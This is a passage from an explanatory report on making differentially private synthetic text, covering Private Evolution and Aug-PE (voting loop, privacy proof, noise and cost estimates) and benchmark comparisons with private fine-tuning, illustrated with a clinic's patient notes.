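2. Assign each conversation to its nearest centre, add noise to the cluster sizes, and drop clusters that appear too small.
3. Sample conversations from each remaining cluster, have a language model pick up to five keywords for each from a prepared list, and add noise to the keyword counts.
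4. Have a language model write a summary of each cluster from its most frequent keywords.

The model that writes the summaries receives only keywords, so it can't repeat anything from a conversation, even if it follows instructions badly. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image tools to make.

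In tests on public chatbot conversations, Urania's summaries missed more topics as privacy was strengthened. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a non-private version of the system also appeared in the summaries. Without noise the share was 91%. It fell to 72% at the weakest privacy setting and to 8% at the strongest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting was not very strict. Its total privacy loss across the clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list was ε = 5, compared with ε = 17 for the weakest setting. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, not everything from one user.

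Other measurements in the same tests look much better, but they don't detect the lost topics. Language models acting as judges preferred the private summaries to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons, though both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 in a separate test. The judges compared summaries for one conversation at a time, so their preferences could not reflect whole topics missing from the collection. The private summaries also stayed close in meaning to the non-private ones at every setting, but this test compared each private summary with its nearest non-private counterpart, so a missing topic did not lower the score.

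*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions instead. A language model identifies the attributes the questions involve, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggests. It then builds categories for each attribute, partly from noisy counts of what the records contain and partly from general knowledge. The model sorts every record into these categories, and an existing algorithm turns the results into a private synthetic table.

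A language model correctly answered 63% of questions about WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when given SHIP's table at ε = 1 and 6% when given Urania's summaries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours SHIP, which they designed for such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. Their reference answers also use the same three-level categories as SHIP. SHIP did poorly when they asked for the sequence of topics in each conversation, even at ε = 10. It returned mostly short sequences because each long one was too rare to distinguish from the noise.

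## How is private text made when the model returns only text?

The clinic can influence its commercial generator only through prompts, and it can't put real notes in them. Private Evolution (PE) instead uses the real notes as votes on text the generator has already written.

### The original method for images

Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) developed PE for pictures in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*. They expected that a large image model could produce pictures close to those in a private collection, but would rarely do so by chance. To make such pictures more common, PE borrows from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select the fittest members of a population and alter them to make the next one. PE only needs an API that can generate random pictures and variations of a given picture.

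A candidate's fitness is the number of private pictures that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. This keeps the population varied. Ten near-identical candidates split one group of private pictures among them, so a candidate that resembles a different group can have a higher count than any of the ten. PE adds noise to the counts, uses a threshold to remove candidates whose counts come from noise, and draws "parents" at random in proportion to the remaining counts. Variations of the parents then replace the whole population.

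Each candidate is replaced by its variations, so Lin and colleagues scored it by what those variations would look like. In a step they call lookahead, they generated eight variations of each candidate, averaged their embeddings, and used the average to represent the candidate when counting the private pictures' votes.

### Aug-PE step by step

Xie and colleagues kept this loop for text but changed most of its parts. In the pseudocode below, N is the number of synthetic texts wanted, L is the pool's size divided by N, T is the number of rounds, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

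```
embed every private record on the data holder's machine
pool = L × N texts that the generator writes from generic prompts

repeat T times:
    embed every candidate in the pool
    set every candidate's votes to 0
    for each private record:
        find the candidate with the nearest embedding
        add 1 to that candidate's votes
    for each candidate:
        add random noise with standard deviation σ to its votes
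    winners = the N candidates with the most noisy votes
    if this was the last round: return winners
    pool = winners + (L − 1) variations of each winner
```

With N = 2,000 and L = 4, the clinic would start with 8,000 invented notes. Each real note counts as a vote for the candidate most like it, even if none is a close match, so a note about a child's ear infection might count for a candidate about an adult with a sore throat. The clinic keeps the 2,000 candidates with the highest noisy vote counts. The generator then writes three variations of each, which brings the pool back to 8,000, and one of the new notes may be about a child with earache.

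Only the clinic's own computer handles the real notes. The generator receives generic prompts in the first round and text it generated earlier in later rounds. The clinic must run the embedding model itself, because using a commercial embedding service would require sending it the notes.

Xie and colleagues show how the text changes by running the loop on a single private restaurant review, without noise. The review praises "real deal Mexican food" in a named Pennsylvania town and mentions sliced radishes and pumpkin seeds. GPT-3.5's first candidate was about a taco stand. By the second round it mentioned Mexican food, and by the fifth "authentic Mexican food". The candidates never mentioned the town or the radishes, and they came to include margaritas, which are not in the real review. Voting moved the text towards the right subject and tone, but the generator made up the details.

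The meaning of L differs between papers. In Ponomareva and colleagues' pseudocode for Aug-PE, L counts only the variations, so their L = 3 is the same as L = 4 here. Their pseudocode, like the version above, leaves out the variations that the original algorithm generates after the final vote but never uses.

### Getting varied text from prompts

An image model starts each picture from fresh random noise, so the same prompt produces different pictures. But a language model given the same prompt thousands of times tends to write similar texts. Xie and colleagues therefore put a randomly chosen keyword into each prompt. For Yelp reviews, they drew the keywords from 100 subcategories that ChatGPT listed for each type of business, such as steakhouses and bistros for restaurants. They call these subcategories pseudo-classes. For medical abstracts and reviews of machine-learning papers, they used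 a list of imagined writers, such as a clinical researcher or a robotics engineer.

The clinic could ask for "a primary-care visit note, urgency: same day, keyword: dizziness", using keywords that the generator suggests. The keywords must not come from the real notes, since anything a staff member copies from the notes into a prompt bypasses the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that Xie and colleagues' prompts depend on good knowledge of the data, including Yelp's categories and rating scale and the typical format of research papers. It is unclear how to write good prompts for records that nobody may read and that resemble nothing public, whereas the rough form of a visit note is widely known. Chien and colleagues' method, MAPLE, addresses this problem by giving the generator a private summary of the data.

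The prompt also gives each synthetic note its label, which the urgency sorter needs for training. The clinic would run the loop separately for each level of urgency, with real notes voting only for candidates at their own level. Each real note still has only one vote, so running separate loops uses no more of the privacy budget. The clinic must also decide how many notes to make at each level. When the classes differ in size, Lin and colleagues suggest using noisy counts of the real labels, which takes a small part of the budget. Xie and colleagues treat the labels as non-private.

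### Writing variations

Image services often have a built-in function for making variations of a picture. Lin and colleagues' version adds noise to the picture and has the model remove it. More noise makes the result differ more from the original. They reduced the noise from round to round, so they searched widely at first and made small corrections later.

Language models have no such function, so Xie and colleagues wrote prompts that do the same job. One prompt asks the model to rephrase the candidate, often in a randomly chosen tone such as "in a creative way". The other asks the model to fill in blanks that replace a share of the candidate's tokens (half in the main GPT-3.5 experiments). Using more blanks leaves more for the model to invent, as adding more noise does in the image version. The candidate is always synthetic, so the blanks never hide parts of a real record.

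The better prompt depends on the generator. GPT-2, which isn't trained to follow instructions, often left the blanks empty, so Xie and colleagues had it rephrase text instead. GPT-3.5 did best when filling in blanks. Some calls failed, for instance when GPT-3.5 refused to answer. Xie and colleagues removed most of these failures at the end by deleting paper reviews under 100 tokens and abstracts under 50. This deletion is post-processing, so it doesn't affect privacy.

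### Matching the length of real texts

All pictures in a dataset can have the same dimensions, but text collections usually contain many short texts and a few long ones. An API user who sets a low limit on output length loses the long texts, and one who sets a high limit may pay for text that nobody needs. Aug-PE sets a separate target for each variation:

target = max(w + r, 25 words)

Here w is the number of words in the candidate and r is a random number with a standard deviation of 40 for Yelp and 60 for the other datasets. For a 60-word candidate and r = −22, the prompt specifies exactly 38 words, and the program sets the output limit to match. The random number has nothing to do with privacy and is there to vary the candidates' lengths, so that voting can select among them.

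With GPT-3.5, the lengths of the synthetic texts moved closer to those of the real texts over the rounds, apart from a spike near 30 tokens caused by the 25-word minimum. GPT-2 and Llama 2 followed length instructions poorly, so Xie and colleagues gave them a fixed length limit.

### Choosing and keeping the winners

The image version draws parents at random in proportion to their votes, so a popular candidate can be drawn many times. Xie and colleagues found that these repeats made the text worse. Aug-PE instead ranks the candidates by votes and takes each of the top N once. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) also singles out this difference between the two algorithms. The disadvantage of ranking is that a winner with 500 votes gets the same number of variations as one with 50. Vote counts determine which candidates survive, but they affect how common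 each kind of text becomes only indirectly, through how many similar candidates win.

Aug-PE also keeps the candidates that win the vote in the pool, because a language model may turn a good note into a bad one when it rephrases it. This makes lookahead unnecessary, since candidates that receive votes can survive unchanged. Lookahead also worked poorly for text, because variations of a text can differ so much that their average embedding no longer represents the original.

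The image version uses lookahead, which makes several variations of each candidate just to score it. Aug-PE drops lookahead and uses the saved API calls to add the same number of variations to the pool, where each can receive votes. With GPT-2 as the generator and no noise, all these changes together raised the accuracy of a classifier that predicts Yelp ratings from 44.9% to 67.5%. With GPT-3.5 they made little difference on Yelp, and Xie and colleagues default to the image version's settings for that combination. The changes therefore seem to matter most when the generator is weak.

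### Why the output is differentially private

PE's privacy proof has four steps. It is simpler than the proof for DP-SGD because every record votes in every PE round, whereas DP-SGD trains on random batches.

1. One record changes one count by 1. Take a fixed pool and compare the votes from the clinic's notes with the votes from the same notes plus one more. The extra note adds 1 to a single candidate's count and leaves the others alone. The straight-line distance between the two lists of counts is therefore exactly 1, however large the pool is and however unusual the note. The sensitivity is Δ = 1.

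2. Noise makes one round private. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to every count is the Gaussian mechanism. Candidates with no votes need noise too, because otherwise a count that changed from exactly 0 to something else would reveal that a note had been added.

3. Composition covers all T rounds. The second pool depends on the noisy counts from the first round, but once those counts are known, the extra note has no further influence on what the pool contains. The first two steps therefore apply again. With Gaussian noise, T rounds together reveal as much as a single round with noise σ/√T.

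4. Everything else is post-processing. Ranking the candidates, building the prompts, calling the generator and publishing the result use only the noisy counts and text that is already synthetic.

Combining these steps, Xie and colleagues state the exact condition for (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

Φ(√T/(2σ) − εσ/√T) − e^ε · Φ(−√T/(2σ) − εσ/√T) ≤ δ

Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below x. The data holder picks ε, δ and T, then computes the smallest σ that satisfies the condition.

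The guarantee also holds against the company that runs the generator. Lin and colleagues treat that company as untrusted, and their proof covers every intermediate pool as well as the final one. A company that logs all the prompts therefore learns no more about any patient than ε and δ allow.

The proof uses the definition in which one dataset has an extra record. If the definition instead replaces one record with another, a vote may move between candidates, which changes two counts by 1 each. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) notes that a replacement either leaves the vote where it was or moves it completely. If the vote moves, the distance between the old and new counts is √2, so the clinic would need about 1.4 times as much noise for the same ε.

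Protecting a patient rather than a single note requires limiting the patient's total influence. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest scaling each person's votes so that the squares of their votes for each candidate sum to 1. If a patient's four notes choose four different candidates, each vote counts as ½, because 4 × (½)² = 1. If all four notes choose the same candidate, together they count as one vote.

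### How much noise the votes can bear

The clinic can work out the noise before it spends any of its budget. A convenient way is zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which expresses the total privacy loss as a single number, ρ. Each round of voting adds 1/(2σ²) to ρ, so T rounds add up to ρ = T/(2σ²). The standard conversion to the usual budget is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this gives ρ ≈ 0.021. With ten rounds, the noise on each candidate's count is

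σ = √(T/(2ρ)) ≈ 15.5 votes.

With Xie and colleagues' GPT-2 settings, N = 2,000 and L = 7, the clinic would have a pool of 14,000 candidates. Its 10,000 notes would provide an average of 0.7 votes per candidate, well below the noise of 15.5. The 1.9 million Yelp reviews, with a pool of 35,000, provide about 55 votes per candidate. The table compares the average number of votes with the noise for several pool sizes.

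| Private records | Candidates | Average votes | Average votes ÷ noise, 10 rounds | Average votes ÷ noise, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14,000 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 million | 35,000 | 55 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

The required noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so three rounds need only about 8.5 votes. The zCDP conversion overestimates the noise needed. The exact condition gives the same guarantee with about a quarter less noise, σ ≈ 11.8 for ten rounds and 6.5 for three.

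Candidates receive only 0.7 votes on average, but votes from real notes aren't spread evenly, so some candidates can still stand out from the noise. If all 10,000 votes fell on 200 of the 14,000 candidates, 50 each, about 98% of those 200 would reach the top 2,000 even with noise of 15.5. The other 1,800 or so places would go to candidates with no real votes, selected only because of noise. These would still read like plausible notes, but nothing would tie them to this clinic.

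If instead 1,000 candidates each received ten votes, only about 31% of them would survive ten-round noise, compared with 13% of candidates with no votes. With three rounds, the survival rate for candidates with ten votes would rise to 49%, or 62% using the exact condition.

Votes also tend to spread out as the rounds go on. Lin and colleagues observed that at first, the few candidates near the private data get most of the votes. Once the pool contains many variations of those candidates, the votes from the same private records spread across them. Later rounds thus have a weaker signal, and each extra round raises the noise in every round. This favours using few rounds when records are scarce, as long as the starting pool is good enough for a few rounds to suffice.

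In practice, results have been useful even when the average number of votes per candidate was low. Lin and colleagues made good synthetic versions of 50,000 small photographs with a pool of the same size, so the average was one vote, while the noise was about 14. Xie and colleagues ran ten rounds at ε = 1 on 8,396 paper reviews, where the average with GPT-2 was 0.6 votes and the noise was 11.6. The text's performance depended heavily on the generator, which suggests that much of its quality came from the generator's earlier training.

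Without noise, Lin and colleagues found that larger pools always gave better pictures, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something close to each private record. They warn that with noise, a larger pool also leaves fewer votes for each candidate. The clinic can partly avoid this problem by running the loop with a small N and then having the generator write variations of the final notes, which causes no further privacy loss. Lin and colleagues turned 50,000 synthetic pictures into a million this way, and classifiers trained on the larger set were more accurate. For text, Xie and colleagues expect the method to require about the same resources as drawing more samples from a fine-tuned generator, but they did not test it. The added variations are never compared with the real notes, so they may drift away from the clinic's style.

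*SelPE* (2026), a later variant for structured text, uses the privacy budget for a small number of private selections instead of noisy counts. It gives the generator the selected texts as examples to follow, alongside contrasting texts to avoid. It is meant for cases like the clinic's, where a full list of counts would be mostly noise.

### What a run costs

The generator writes L × N texts for the first pool and (L − 1) × N variations after every vote except the last. The total number of calls is therefore

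N × (1 + T(L − 1)).

Xie and colleagues used L = 4 and T = 10 with GPT-3.5 for abstracts and paper reviews, which takes 31 calls per finished text.

This cost estimate assumes that an average call has 600 input tokens, including instructions and an example, and 300 output tokens. On October 10, 2026, CostBench, a price-tracking site, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. An Anthropic rate card lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

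| Run | Calls | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 notes, L = 7, 10 rounds | 122,000 | $26 | $1,281 |
| 2,000 notes, L = 4, 10 rounds | 62,000 | $13 | $651 |
| 2,000 notes, L = 4, 3 rounds | 20,000 | $4 | $210 |
| 500 notes, L = 4, 3 rounds, then 4,500 further variations | 9,500 | $2 | $100 |

Both companies halve these prices for batch jobs, which return results later. Batches suit PE because the calls within a round don't depend on each other, but each round has to wait for the previous vote, so ten rounds mean waiting for ten batches in turn. Models that reason at length before they answer can cost several times more, since providers usually bill the reasoning as output.

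The clinic itself does little computation. With 10,000 notes and 8,000 candidates, each round of voting requires 80 million comparisons between embeddings, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. For a dataset of this size, the number of private records limits the result far more than the price of the API does.

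## How does this text compare with the output of fine-tuned models?

Private Evolution can use a much stronger generator than private fine-tuning can, but it cannot train that generator on the private data. Researchers disagree about which difference matters more, partly because their comparisons use different generators, data and measures.

### How researchers score synthetic text

The most direct test is to train a downstream model on the synthetic text and test it on real text. The clinic would train its urgency sorter on synthetic notes and measure its accuracy on real notes set aside beforehand. To interpret that accuracy, the clinic needs a lower reference point from a classifier that always gives the most common label and an upper one from a classifier trained on real text.

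For texts without labels, researchers often train a small language model on the synthetic text and measure its next-word accuracy, which is how often its top prediction for the next word of a real text is correct. Much of this score comes from grammar and stock phrases, so a model can do fairly well without learning anything specific to the private records.

Other measures compare the two collections directly, without a downstream model. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which comes from image research, computes an embedding of every text and summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance matrix M of its embeddings. The distance is

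FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(M₁ + M₂ − 2(M₁M₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two collections with the same mean and covariance have a distance of 0. MAUVE sorts the embeddings of both collections into clusters and compares how much of each collection falls into each cluster. It penalises synthetic texts of a kind that the real collection lacks, as well as kinds of real text that the synthetic collection misses. A score near 1 means a close match.

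Both distances depend on the embedding model, and this can favour Private Evolution, which uses embeddings to choose its texts. For Yelp reviews, Xie and colleagues used the same embedding model for voting and for the distances, so they measured closeness in the same space that Aug-PE had searched for close texts.

A better distance score also doesn't guarantee a better downstream model. Xie and colleagues tested Aug-PE on medical abstracts from PubMed, using a different embedding model for the voting. With GPT-2 as the generator, Aug-PE's text had better FID and MAUVE scores than text from private fine-tuning. But a small model trained on Aug-PE's text at ε = 1 had a next-word accuracy of 26.5%, compared with 29.2% for one trained on the fine-tuned generator's text.

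### The 2024 results

Most later work starts from a comparison by Xie and colleagues. They privately fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 and ran Aug-PE with the same three models. They also ran Aug-PE with GPT-3.5, which they could not fine-tune privately. Each method produced 5,000 Yelp reviews, 2,000 reviews of machine-learning papers (from the website OpenReview) and 2,000 PubMed abstracts. The downstream tasks were to predict a Yelp review's star rating, a paper review's recommendation and the next word of an abstract.

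The table shows accuracy on real text in percent. The synthetic texts were all made with ε = 1.

| Training text | Yelp rating | OpenReview rating | PubMed next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately fine-tuned GPT-2-Large | 68.7 | 32.1 | 31.1 |
| Aug-PE with GPT-2-Large | 66.5 | 32.0 | 27.2 |
| Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 | 66.8 | 43.1 | 32.4 |
| Same number of real texts, no privacy | 70.5 | 47.8 | 34.6 |
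| All real texts, no privacy | 76.0 | 50.8 | 47.6 |

With GPT-3.5, Aug-PE scored slightly lower than fine-tuned models on Yelp, slightly higher on PubMed and 11 points higher on OpenReview. The Yelp difference is too small to mean much, since a different setting of Aug-PE scored 67.9 instead of 66.8 with the same generator and privacy budget.

The large win on OpenReview is over a baseline whose synthetic text was essentially useless for training a classifier to predict ratings. That classifier scores 32.1%, while always predicting the most common recommendation, "marginally above the acceptance threshold", would score 32.0% on the test reviews.

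### Separating the method from the generator

The second row of the table separates the effect of the method from the effect of the model. With GPT-2-Large, replacing fine-tuning with Aug-PE lowers accuracy by 2.2 points on Yelp, 0.1 on OpenReview and 3.9 on PubMed. Replacing GPT-2-Large with GPT-3.5 then raises it by 0.3, 11.1 and 5.2 points, respectively. Any advantage Aug-PE has over fine-tuning on these three tasks therefore comes from the stronger generator. Some of that gain may come from the prompts, because GPT-3.5 could follow the fill-in-the-blanks instructions and GPT-2 could not.

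Aug-PE did outperform private fine-tuning with the same generator on one other task, predicting a paper review's research area. With the smallest GPT-2, its text gave 37.6% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 32.1% for private fine-tuning and 30.5% for always guessing the most common area. This advantage shrank to one percentage point with GPT-2-Medium and disappeared with GPT-2-Large. The private dataset had only 8,396 reviews, which is few for DP-SGD.

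A stronger generator helps only if it is strong in the field of the private text. On PubMed, Aug-PE did worse with Vicuna (24.9%) and Falcon (24.5%), which each have about 7 billion weights, than with the smallest GPT-2 (26.5%), which has about 0.1 billion. Mixtral, a larger open model, nearly matched GPT-3.5 on OpenReview ratings but scored only 27.1% on PubMed.

The number of texts also affects the result. When Xie and colleagues generated 5,000 abstracts instead of 2,000 with the fine-tuned GPT-2-Large, next-word accuracy rose from 31.1% to 33.0%. This is higher than the 32.4% from 2,000 GPT-3.5 abstracts, though more GPT-3.5 abstracts might also have raised accuracy.

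The result also depends on the downstream model. On the 2,000 PubMed abstracts, the smallest model tested, with 4.4 million weights, did slightly better with the fine-tuned generator's text (23.1% against 22.9%). Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, did clearly better with GPT-3.5's text (56.4% against 52.0%). Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 writes better text and that only larger models can make full use of it.

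### How much the private data adds

GPT-3.5 can already imitate restaurant reviews and medical abstracts. To find out how much the votes contribute, Xie and colleagues also trained downstream models on text that GPT-3.5 generated from generic prompts alone. None of the runs in this table used noise.

| Text from GPT-3.5 | Yelp rating | OpenReview area | OpenReview rating | PubMed next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
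| Generic prompts, no private data | 62.3 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| The same plus variations, no private data | 62.3 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| One round of voting | 64.4 | 39.3 | 42.5 | 32.2 |
| All rounds | 67.9 | 45.4 | 43.5 | 32.7 |

The full search added 11.0 points on research areas and 5.6 on Yelp ratings, but only 1.5 on OpenReview ratings and 0.8 on PubMed. Variations without votes added 2 points on research areas and made almost no difference elsewhere, so the improvement came mainly from the private data and not from extra calls to the generator.

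GPT-3.5 had most of its lead over fine-tuned GPT-2-Large before the votes were used. It scored 42.0% on OpenReview ratings and 31.9% on PubMed without using any private records, and therefore with perfect privacy. GPT-2-Large scored 32.1% and 31.1% when fine-tuned at ε = 1. At the same ε, the votes raised GPT-3.5's scores by only 1.1 and 0.5 points.

The small contribution of the private data also helps explain why Aug-PE seems to tolerate noise so well. On OpenReview ratings, Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 lost only 0.4 points between no noise and ε = 1, while fine-tuned GPT-2-Large fell from 42.9% to 32.1%. Xie and colleagues suggest that noise in the votes does less damage than noise in a model's weights. That may be true, but the votes contributed only 1.5 points to begin with, so noise could remove little. Research areas are a better test because the votes matter more there. Aug-PE kept most of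 the private data's contribution, losing 3.5 of 11.0 points, while fine-tuned GPT-2-Large lost 9.7 points.

The clinic should therefore start with a dataset made from generic prompts alone. If a sorter trained on it does as well as one trained on text from Private Evolution, the clinic has no reason to use privacy budget on the voting. Comparing the two sorters on real notes also uses some of the budget if the clinic relies on the result to decide what to publish.

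### The disagreement over which method is better

Chien and colleagues report that MAPLE, their extension of Aug-PE, can outperform private fine-tuning, which they regard as consistent with the 2024 results. Ponomareva and colleagues favour fine-tuning when records and computing power are plentiful. They recommend Private Evolution for ε below 1 or for small datasets, and describe it as the only method that can work with fewer than about 1,000 records. In their comparison table, they prefer Private Evolution below 5,000 records and fine-tuning above 10,000, which puts the clinic on the boundary.

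Ryan McKenna, Zheng Xu and Peter Kairouz co-authored both the survey and the MAPLE paper. The survey advises organisations that can fine-tune a large model, while the MAPLE paper addresses those that cannot. Both positions can be right if Private Evolution with a good generator beats private fine-tuning of a small model but loses to private fine-tuning of a large one.

The fine-tuned models in the MAPLE comparison were small. For OpenReview, Chien and colleagues copied the fine-tuning results from the 2024 paper, so a 2019 model with at most 774 million weights was compared with Qwen2.5, a 2024 model with 7 billion. Ponomareva and colleagues cite private fine-tuning of models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which should write much better text. But MAPLE was at a disadvantage in one respect, because it had to learn the review labels privately, while the 2024 experiments treated them as public.

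Fine-tuned models can also be at a disadvantage because they don't get the general knowledge of the data that people write into Aug-PE's prompts. *Struct-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for text with a fixed structure, deals with this by including two versions of private fine-tuning, one that generates text without instructions and one that follows the same instructions as Aug-PE.

Luck can also decide close comparisons, because the noise and the generator's output differ from run to run. Chien and colleagues report single runs, which they describe as common practice. Xie and colleagues trained each downstream model three times and averaged the results, but this only reduces the effect of luck in that training. Repeating the whole experiment would require making a new synthetic dataset each time, which is expensive.

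### Tests with the same generator

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) compared private fine-tuning with Aug-PE in *SynBench*, using nine specialist datasets from medicine, finance and law. They used the same Llama models for both, so neither method had a stronger generator. They trained three kinds of classifier on each synthetic dataset and measured micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each text has one label and also works when texts have several.

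The table gives the average score of the three classifiers at ε = 1, with the 1-billion-weight Llama as the generator. The datasets are in order of size.

| Private records | Number | Private fine-tuning | Aug-PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summaries (n2c2) | 620 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| Short financial news | 3,876 | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| EU legal documents | 4,942 | 33.1 | 53.7 |
| Hospital discharge summaries (MIMIC) | 4,971 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
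| Online posts about drug side effects (PsyTAR) | 5,102 | 38.2 | 54.1 |
| Long financial news | 5,620 | 59.2 | 45.4 |
| Legal reasoning cases | 7,999 | 37.6 | 50.3 |
| Financial tweets | 9,543 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| Sentences from cancer research | 10,301 | 10.6 | 6.3 |

Each method won on four datasets, and they tied on the financial tweets. The results only weakly support the advice to use Private Evolution for small datasets. Aug-PE won on the smallest dataset, but each method won on two of the four datasets with fewer than 5,000 records.

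Some of these wins are worth little. On the legal reasoning cases, no method did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. On the cancer sentences, that guess scored 9.1, while training on real sentences gave about 71. Even on the MIMIC summaries, the dataset most like the clinic's, the better method scored 63.0, compared with 52.5 for guessing the most common label and about 75 for training on real data.

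Without noise, fine-tuning beat Aug-PE on every dataset except the EU documents, where it did not do better with most classifiers. This matches the 2024 results with GPT-2. Fine-tuning learns more from the records than voting does, but also loses more when noise is added. The comparison shows what the methods contribute, but it understates what the clinic could get from a commercial model, because a model with 1 billion weights is a weak generator for Aug-PE.

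The MIMIC results also show how much luck can affect scores. The table gives the same averages for all four privacy budgets, although scores should rise with ε.

| Method on MIMIC | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning | 49.3 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Aug-PE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 61.8 | 65.7 |

Aug-PE did better at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1, and the leading method changed twice. Sun and colleagues trained each classifier three times on the same synthetic dataset, so their error ranges don't include the variation from generating that dataset. They found no consistent link between privacy budget and score across most of the datasets, and think the most likely reason is that the methods don't make use of a larger budget. The large gap at ε = 0.5 fits the advice to use Private Evolution under strict privacy, but differences of five or six points on one dataset could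 easily be due to chance.

Distribution distances rank the methods differently from classifier scores. On the posts about drug side effects at ε = 1, fine-tuned text had a MAUVE score of 0.37 and Aug-PE's text only 0.02, yet classifiers trained on Aug-PE's text scored 16 points higher. A generator can imitate the style of the posts without making each post's label clear, and the reverse is also possible.

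### Benchmarks that the generator has already seen

Researchers can't publish truly secret text, so they test these methods on public datasets that they treat as private. The generator's original training data may have included those texts. If so, the generator can imitate them closely without learning much from the supposedly private records, and the synthetic text looks better than it would for a real clinic's notes.

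Xie and colleagues tried to avoid this by collecting reviews of papers submitted to a 2023 conference and abstracts published in the first week of August 2023, after the models they used had been trained. This precaution does not cover models trained later. Qwen2.5, the generator for MAPLE, came out in September 2024, when the same paper reviews had been public for over a year. Its pretraining data may include them, while that of the GPT-2 baseline, which dates from 2019, cannot. In 2023, Kurakin and colleagues instead trained the generator from scratch on text that excluded the test data.

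Sun and colleagues measured the effect by searching for the "private" texts in RedPajama, a large public web collection that resembles Llama's unpublished training data. Datasets with more overlap tended to have higher MAUVE scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This is suggestive at best, because it is based on at most nine datasets, and texts that are common on the web may simply be easier to imitate.

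Sun and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. About half of the cancer-research sentences appear in that data. They made several private datasets with increasing shares of these overlapping sentences and generated synthetic text from each. Downstream scores rose with the share, by up to 3.4%. This effect is larger than many of the differences between methods, but too small to explain an 11-point win.

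Private Evolution may gain more than fine-tuning does from overlap between the private data and pretraining data, since it relies entirely on what the generator has already learned. One of Aug-PE's largest wins was on the posts about drug side effects, 9.5% of which appeared in RedPajama even though access to the dataset requires an agreement.

### Facts that the generator cannot know

The most demanding comparison of 2026, *ContinuousBench* by Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), tests whether synthetic text can pass on new information. They argue that earlier tests could not show this. Current models can already do tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, so a high score may not depend on the private data. A strong generator can also pass its own knowledge to a weaker downstream model without using the private data.

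The benchmark has two collections of about 200,000 training texts each. One describes invented creatures, with their types, abilities and sizes, and the other contains news articles published after the models' training ended. Each test question is about a fact supported by about 200 or more separate texts, so differential privacy does not require the synthetic text to omit it. The same model, from Google's Gemma 3 family, generates the synthetic text and then trains on it, so it gets no help from a stronger model.

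The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly after training.

| Training text | Model size | Invented creatures | Recent news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Real texts | 1 billion | 88.2 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned generator, no privacy | 1 billion | 86.3 | 53.0 |
| Aug-PE, ε = 10 | 1 billion | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| None | 4 billion | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real texts | 4 billion | 96.4 | 70.4 |
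| Fine-tuned generator, no privacy | 4 billion | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 100 | 4 billion | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 10 | 4 billion | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Synthetic text can carry new facts almost as well as real text when the generator is fine-tuned without noise. With private fine-tuning, the text lost nearly all of these facts, even at ε = 100. At ε = 10, training on this text left the larger model worse at news questions than no training at all. MAUVE scores fell much less. For the invented creatures, MAUVE fell from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10, while correct answers fell from 92.5% to 3.9%.

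Liu and colleagues tested whether the facts were lost during private training or later, when the generator wrote its text. They trained the question-answering model privately on the real texts instead of on synthetic text. It did only slightly better, so most of the loss happens in private training. They tentatively attribute this to gradient clipping, because unfamiliar names and numbers produce large gradients, which clipping shortens the most.

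Aug-PE failed for a different reason. Its generator had no information about the creatures or the news events, so its candidates didn't contain the right facts for the votes to select. An instruction-following version of the generator did no better. A commercial model might have more information about the news, but not about the invented creatures. Fine-tuning could at least improve with more records or less noise. On the news questions, text from private fine-tuning began to help when about 600 or more articles supported a fact.

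This test is much harder than what the clinic needs. An urgency sorter mostly has to recognise familiar complaints in the clinic's style of writing, and a commercial model already contains the medical knowledge. The result matters more if the clinic hopes other researchers will discover something new in its synthetic notes. If 200 of its patients had an unknown side effect from a new drug, the synthetic notes from either method would probably not show it, even if they looked much like the real ones.

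## Why does the voting move towards the private data, and when does it fail?

A vote in Private Evolution shows only which candidate is closest to a real note. The synthetic notes still improve because some variations of a candidate happen to resemble the real notes more than the original did, and those variations receive the votes. Researchers' proofs of how quickly this works depend on conditions that real text may not meet. When those conditions fail, the method can stall or leave a whole group of patients out of the synthetic notes.

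### Measuring the distance between two collections

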